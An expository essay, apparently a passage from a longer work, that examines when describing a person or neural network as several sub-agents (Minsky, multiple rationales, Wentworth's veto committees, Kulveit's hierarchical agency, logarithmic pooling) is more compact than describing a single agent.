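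In Minsky's model of a child's mind, the agents Builder and Wrecker may disagree about whether a tower is high enough. Minsky assumes that a long dispute weakens the agent above them, Play-with-Blocks, so Play-with-Dolls may take over. If the dispute continues, it weakens Play as well, and Eat or Sleep may take over. This division into agents predicts that a child who can't decide whether a tower is finished may well wander off and do something unrelated, which doesn't follow from "the child wants to play with blocks".

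From outside, Minsky's Builder seems to know how to make towers, but inside there are only switches that turn one another on and off. According to *The Agents of the Mind*, the book's opening section, explaining a mind by parts that have thoughts of their own would be circular. The idea came partly from a robot that Minsky and Seymour Papert built to stack blocks. Singh's *Examining the Society of Mind* recounts that the robot could rarely make out an object's shape by vision alone, and also needed knowledge about which objects to expect. This is good evidence that a mind needs many processes, but it doesn't show that the processes have different goals.

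### A ranking for every choice

In *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002) study how much of a person's behaviour can be explained by several goals, each a ranking of the options. The person chooses one option from every possible menu. Someone with a single ranking who picks steak from a long menu will still pick it when other dishes are removed. In a well-known example, a diner breaks this rule by ordering chicken when the menu has only steak and chicken, but steak when it also has frog's legs. Two rankings explain the diner's choices, one for menus with frog's legs and one for menus without.

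In the same way, a donor may have a generous ranking and a selfish one. Offered a choice between giving £10 and giving nothing, the donor gives £10. When giving £500 is also an option, the donor considers that first because it is the most generous, finds it too expensive, falls back on self-interest and gives nothing. But two motives don't always require two rankings. Suppose another donor chooses the most generous option if it is generous enough, and otherwise chooses selfishly. A single ranking can describe this donor's choices, with the sufficiently generous options first, in order of generosity, and the rest below them, in order of self-interest.

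Kalai and colleagues count a set of rankings as an explanation if every choice is the best available option by at least one of them. With *N* options, *N* rankings can explain any choices, since we can put a different option at the top of each, but *N* − 1 are enough. We pick an option *b* that the person doesn't choose from the full menu, and for each other option we write a ranking with that option first and *b* second. If the person chooses something other than *b*, the ranking with that option at the top explains it. If the person chooses *b*, the menu isn't the full one, so it lacks some option *x*, and *b* is the best available option in the ranking that starts with *x*.

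Kalai and colleagues also prove that as *N* grows, nearly all patterns of choice need the full *N* − 1 rankings. The bound in their proof puts the share of patterns that need fewer rankings below 0.2% for 20 options and below one in 10²²⁹ for 30.

Without a limit on the number of rankings, this kind of split puts almost no constraint on the choices. Ten options make 1,013 menus of two or more, and recording a choice from every menu takes about 2,290 bits. The nine rankings above allow every choice from every menu except *b* from the full menu. Knowing them shortens the record by a fraction of a bit, but stating them can take up to 196 bits. We would still need almost the whole record to say which of the nine selves was in charge each time.

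Some simple habits also need many rankings:

| How the person chooses among 100 options | Rankings needed |
|---|---|
| The best option | 1 |
| By one of two rankings, depending on whether there are frog's legs | 2 |
| The second-best option | 7 |
| The middle candidate on a left-right line | 41 to 91 |
| Almost any other pattern | 99 |

People sometimes choose the second-largest slice of cake, perhaps to avoid looking greedy, or the second-cheapest wine because they distrust the cheapest. One ranking and the rule "take the second" describe this exactly, and dividing the person into seven selves makes the description much longer. The diner with two rankings may also be one agent, who wants steak only from a good kitchen and takes frog's legs on the menu as a sign of one. The two rankings would then come from different beliefs about the kitchen, not from conflicting goals.

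Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that counting rankings is crude, because an explanation also needs a simple rule for when each ranking applies. They suggest that a person who always takes the middle option may be balancing two opposed rankings, which their method doesn't allow. *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* studies selves whose utilities combine at each choice. Under certain conditions on how they combine, a person typically needs at most five selves for each "mistake", or departure from consistent choice. Five per mistake is still a lot. Ranking ten options takes 22 bits, while specifying one exceptional menu and the choice from it takes at most 14, so adding a self shortens the description only if it accounts for at least two exceptions.

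### A committee in which every member has a veto

Somebody may refuse to swap a mushroom pizza for a pepperoni one and also refuse the reverse, whereas an indifferent person would accept a free swap in either direction. John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) calls such preferences incomplete, and represents the person as a committee in which any member can veto a swap. One member wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms. The committee will swap a plain pizza for either kind, and either kind for a pizza with both toppings. But it won't swap pepperoni for mushroom or the reverse, because one member would lose.

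With a finite number of options, a committee of this kind can represent any preferences that don't go round in a circle. The smallest number of members it needs is called the order dimension of the preferences, which is two in this example. Unlike the selves with separate rankings, which can fit everything, the committee can't fit circular preferences. It therefore can't lose money by paying for swaps that lead back to where it started.

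We don't need a committee for these four pizzas, though. One agent that scores plain pizza 0, a single topping 1 and both toppings 2, and swaps only for a higher score, makes the same decision as the committee on all 12 possible swaps. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) gives an example where no such scores can reproduce the decisions. John and David, who have to share a pizza, value the toppings as follows.

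| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

John and David would both swap mushroom pizza for pepperoni, but one of them vetoes any swap between anchovy and either of these. A single agent would have to give anchovy the same score as both mushroom and pepperoni, so it couldn't prefer pepperoni to mushroom. John and David could also be two parts of one person.

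The split hardly matters with five toppings, because an agent that gives anchovy and pepperoni the same score gets 19 of the 20 possible swaps right. It matters far more with 100 options. Suppose two members disagree about half of the 4,950 pairs. Their two rankings take 1,050 bits, because the second ranking states the exceptions compactly. Describing the same person with one ranking, plus a yes or no for each pair to record whether the person refuses to swap at all, takes about 5,475 bits.

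But the committee can also be much longer than the behaviour it describes. Take 50 starters and 50 main courses, numbered 1 to 50, and a person who would swap any starter for any main course except the one with the same number. For each number, some member has to prefer the starter, or nobody would veto the swap. No member can do this for two numbers. A member who preferred starter 1 to main 1 and starter 2 to main 2 would rank

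starter 1 > main 1 > starter 2 > main 2 > starter 1,

which is a circle. The committee therefore needs at least 50 members, and their rankings take about 26,000 bits, although one sentence describes the person.

Wentworth extends the method to people whose preferences depend on their past. Someone may prefer New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. We can treat "New York after Washington" and "New York after Philadelphia" as different options. Each distinction makes the rankings longer. If we distinguish every possible history, nobody ever returns to the same option, so preferences can't go in a circle and a committee can again describe any preferences.

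Wentworth suggests that human behaviour roughly matches a committee of this kind. If we could scan a whole brain and work out its preferences, Wentworth would bet on finding several optimisers negotiating with each other, rather than a single one, though probably neither description is complete.

### Parts that sign a contract

Wentworth later changed position, because committee members can do better by giving up some of their vetoes. Suppose half the time John and David have mushroom and somebody offers them anchovy, and the other half they have anchovy and somebody offers them pepperoni. They refuse both offers, so David's average is 2 and John's is 1.5. If John agrees in advance to accept anchovy for mushroom, and David agrees to accept pepperoni for anchovy, they end up with anchovy as often as before, and with pepperoni instead of mushroom. David's average rises to 2.5 and John's to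 2. They also now share one complete ranking: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

This contract doesn't always suit both of them. If pepperoni is offered three times as often as anchovy, David's average falls from 2.5 to 2.25. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by holding a lottery when the contract is signed. If David has only a one-in-three chance of giving up the veto, they have anchovy as often as before, and each gains 0.25 on average. Wentworth and Lorell argue that members can always gain from such a contract when no single set of scores fits their choices. A committee with no such gains left behaves like one agent, and its description shrinks from two rankings of 100 options to one.

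The argument is informal, and *Why Not Subagents?* lists several weak points. One is that the members ignore the future when they trade but consider it when they sign contracts. Another is that members who expect different offers may not find a lottery that both accept, although they could also bet on their disagreement, as Nadia and Tom did on the weather.

For parts of a mind, I'd expect enforcement to be a larger problem.

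Two people can hold each other to a contract, but a person who resolves on Sunday to stop buying snacks may find on Monday that the part of them that gave up its veto still objects. If such resolutions usually fail, the person continues to act like a committee, and the longer description with two rankings remains the accurate one.

### Wholes and parts of the same kind

Each member of Wentworth's committee has a ranking, but the committee has only a list of swaps it accepts, so it is a different kind of thing from its members. In *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), the researcher Jan Kulveit calls for a theory in which the whole and its parts are mathematical objects of the same kind, so that any whole can be part of something larger. These objects should represent beliefs and goals, and the theory should describe real situations, including conflicts between a whole and its parts. In Filan's interview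 *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Kulveit counts a system as an agent if its description from the intentional stance is short and efficient.

Kulveit's main example is a cult. Its members approve of what they do and want what the cult wants, so comparing their goals with the cult's reveals no problem. But they seem to have lost some of their ability to act for themselves. Voting theory describes how members' preferences produce a group decision, but has no easy way to describe how the group influences its members' preferences, as when a company wants its employees to be more loyal. Kulveit thinks the relation between a market and its traders describes both directions of influence well.

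Kulveit also thinks of a single mind as a group of agents. Kulveit's own desires include reducing the risks from advanced AI, drinking good tea and spending time with a partner. One desire could suppress the others, but Kulveit hopes for an arrangement in which each desire does better as part of the whole. Vanessa Kosoy points out in a comment that a good theory might instead let us keep treating people as single agents.

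### When every part can gain

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) meets Kulveit's first requirement by representing every agent as a set of probabilities for outcomes. As in active inference, an agent gives high probability to the outcomes it tries to bring about. Its satisfaction with an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. A group of agents also has its own set of probabilities, so the group is an agent of the same kind.

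There are two main ways to combine the members, using the same two kinds of average as for the duellists' beliefs. Linear pooling uses the arithmetic average, and logarithmic pooling uses the geometric one,

P(outcome) = P₁(outcome)^β₁ × … × Pₙ(outcome)^βₙ / Z,

where the weights β add up to one and Z makes the probabilities do so too. A member gains if its average satisfaction is higher under the group's probabilities than under its own.

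Suppose two parts of Maya both favour a walk on Saturday. The first would also consider working but almost never going to a party, while the second would also consider going to a party but almost never working. The results below give the two parts equal weight and use base-2 logarithms.

| | Work | Walk | Party | First part's average satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First part alone | 29.9% | 70% | 0.1% | −0.89 |
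| Second part alone | 0.1% | 70% | 29.9% | −3.34 |
| Linear pool | 15% | 70% | 15% | −2.12 |
| Logarithmic pool | 2.35% | 95.3% | 2.35% | −0.77 |

Linear pooling has the same effect as letting a randomly chosen part decide, so the first part often gets a party it doesn't want. Logarithmic pooling makes an outcome unlikely if either part gives it a probability near zero. The first part gains from logarithmic pooling, and so does the second, because its figures mirror the first's.

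Lee and colleagues prove that linear pooling can never make one member better off without making another worse off. Logarithmic pooling can benefit every member if there are at least three outcomes, but not if there are only two. To see why, suppose Maya can only work or walk, and the first part gives walking a higher probability than the second does. The pooled probability of walking lies between the two. It is lower than the first part's probability, which benefits that part only if its probability was below 50%. It is higher than the second part's probability, which benefits that part only if its probability was above 50%. These conditions can't both hold, because the first part's probability was higher than the second's.

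For some sets of agents, no choice of weights lets them all gain. Even when an agent gains by joining a group, one of its own parts may lose. For example, a person may do well in a hard-working team while the part of that person that wants to sleep does badly. The theory can therefore describe some conflicts between an agent and its parts. However, its main results use the same probabilities for what an agent expects and what it wants, so it has no simple way to represent a part of Maya that expects rain but hopes for sun.

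We also can't tell from the description which parts a person has. Lee and colleagues prove that any agent is the logarithmic pool of any number of different parts. We can even choose some of the parts in advance, however strange, and add two more that make the pool equal the original agent. "Part of Maya loves filling in tax forms" is therefore compatible with anything Maya does, unless we also say how strong that part is and what the others want. Lee and colleagues apply the theory to neural networks and note that the parts need not correspond to anything identifiable inside a network.

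### Is a mind really a group?

One objection to Kulveit's approach is that a group of agents is a poor model of a human mind, and that the idea is much more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists. On this view, the brain has components with different abilities and tendencies, but these don't behave much like agents, so calling them agents achieves little.

Kulveit maintains that we can reasonably model a mind as a composite. The whole need not be more powerful than its parts. A university's tea appreciation society, for example, has some agency of its own, though far less than its members. Kulveit also believes that people differ in how their desires interact, so a division into parts that describes one person well might not suit another.

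Supporters of splitting one mind into several agents can point to lasting inner conflict. Sotala (2019) calls the picture of a person as one agent with beliefs and goals a "leaky abstraction", a useful simplification that doesn't fully hide the details underneath. *The Mind as an Operating System* (2026) cites clinical records of stable, structured conflict and argues that a coherent agent needs governance, not unity. Stability matters because a part that wants the same thing for years can explain many exceptions, unlike a part invented to explain a single bad evening.

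Sceptics can accept that the brain has many subsystems and still prefer to describe the person as one agent. *Saving the Baby* (Ismael, 2006) sets out Dennett's view that behaviour comes from many autonomous subsystems without central supervision, as in a termite colony. For Dennett, the self is a fiction that makes behaviour easier to describe and predict. If so, finding more subsystems in the brain is no reason to stop describing the person as one agent, because that description doesn't assume a central controller.

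Inconsistent choices don't settle the question either. Nadia and Tom had different discount factors, and together they looked like one person with weak willpower. We could reverse this and describe an impulsive person as a patient part and an impatient part, with two discount factors and a weight. But economists often describe such a person with only two numbers, a constant discount factor and a fixed penalty for anything delayed. The two-part description needs a third number, so it's worth using only if it predicts the person's choices better.

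### From two parts to fifty

Describing a person as several parts can take far fewer numbers than describing her as one agent, if the parts stay the same across situations and only their influence changes. Suppose Maya's behaviour has 100 possible outcomes, and we want to describe it in 50 situations, such as when she is hungry, tired or with friends. Describing her as one agent takes 99 probabilities for each situation, or 4,950 numbers. If a logarithmic pool of k fixed parts fits her behaviour, we need 99 numbers for each part and k − 1 weights for each situation.

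| Parts | Numbers for the parts | Weights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 198 | 50 | 248 |
| 3 | 297 | 100 | 397 |
| 10 | 990 | 450 | 1,440 |
| 33 | 3,267 | 1,600 | 4,867 |
| 50 | 4,950 | 2,450 | 7,400 |

Each extra part adds 149 numbers, so the split is shorter with up to 33 parts and longer with more. For a single situation the split is always longer. For example, three parts take 299 numbers, while one agent takes 99. The saving also depends on a good fit. Three parts can match any behaviour in one situation, but they would almost never match 50 unrelated behaviours if only their weights could change. If three parts did fit Maya in all 50 situations, that would be evidence that the split describes something about her.
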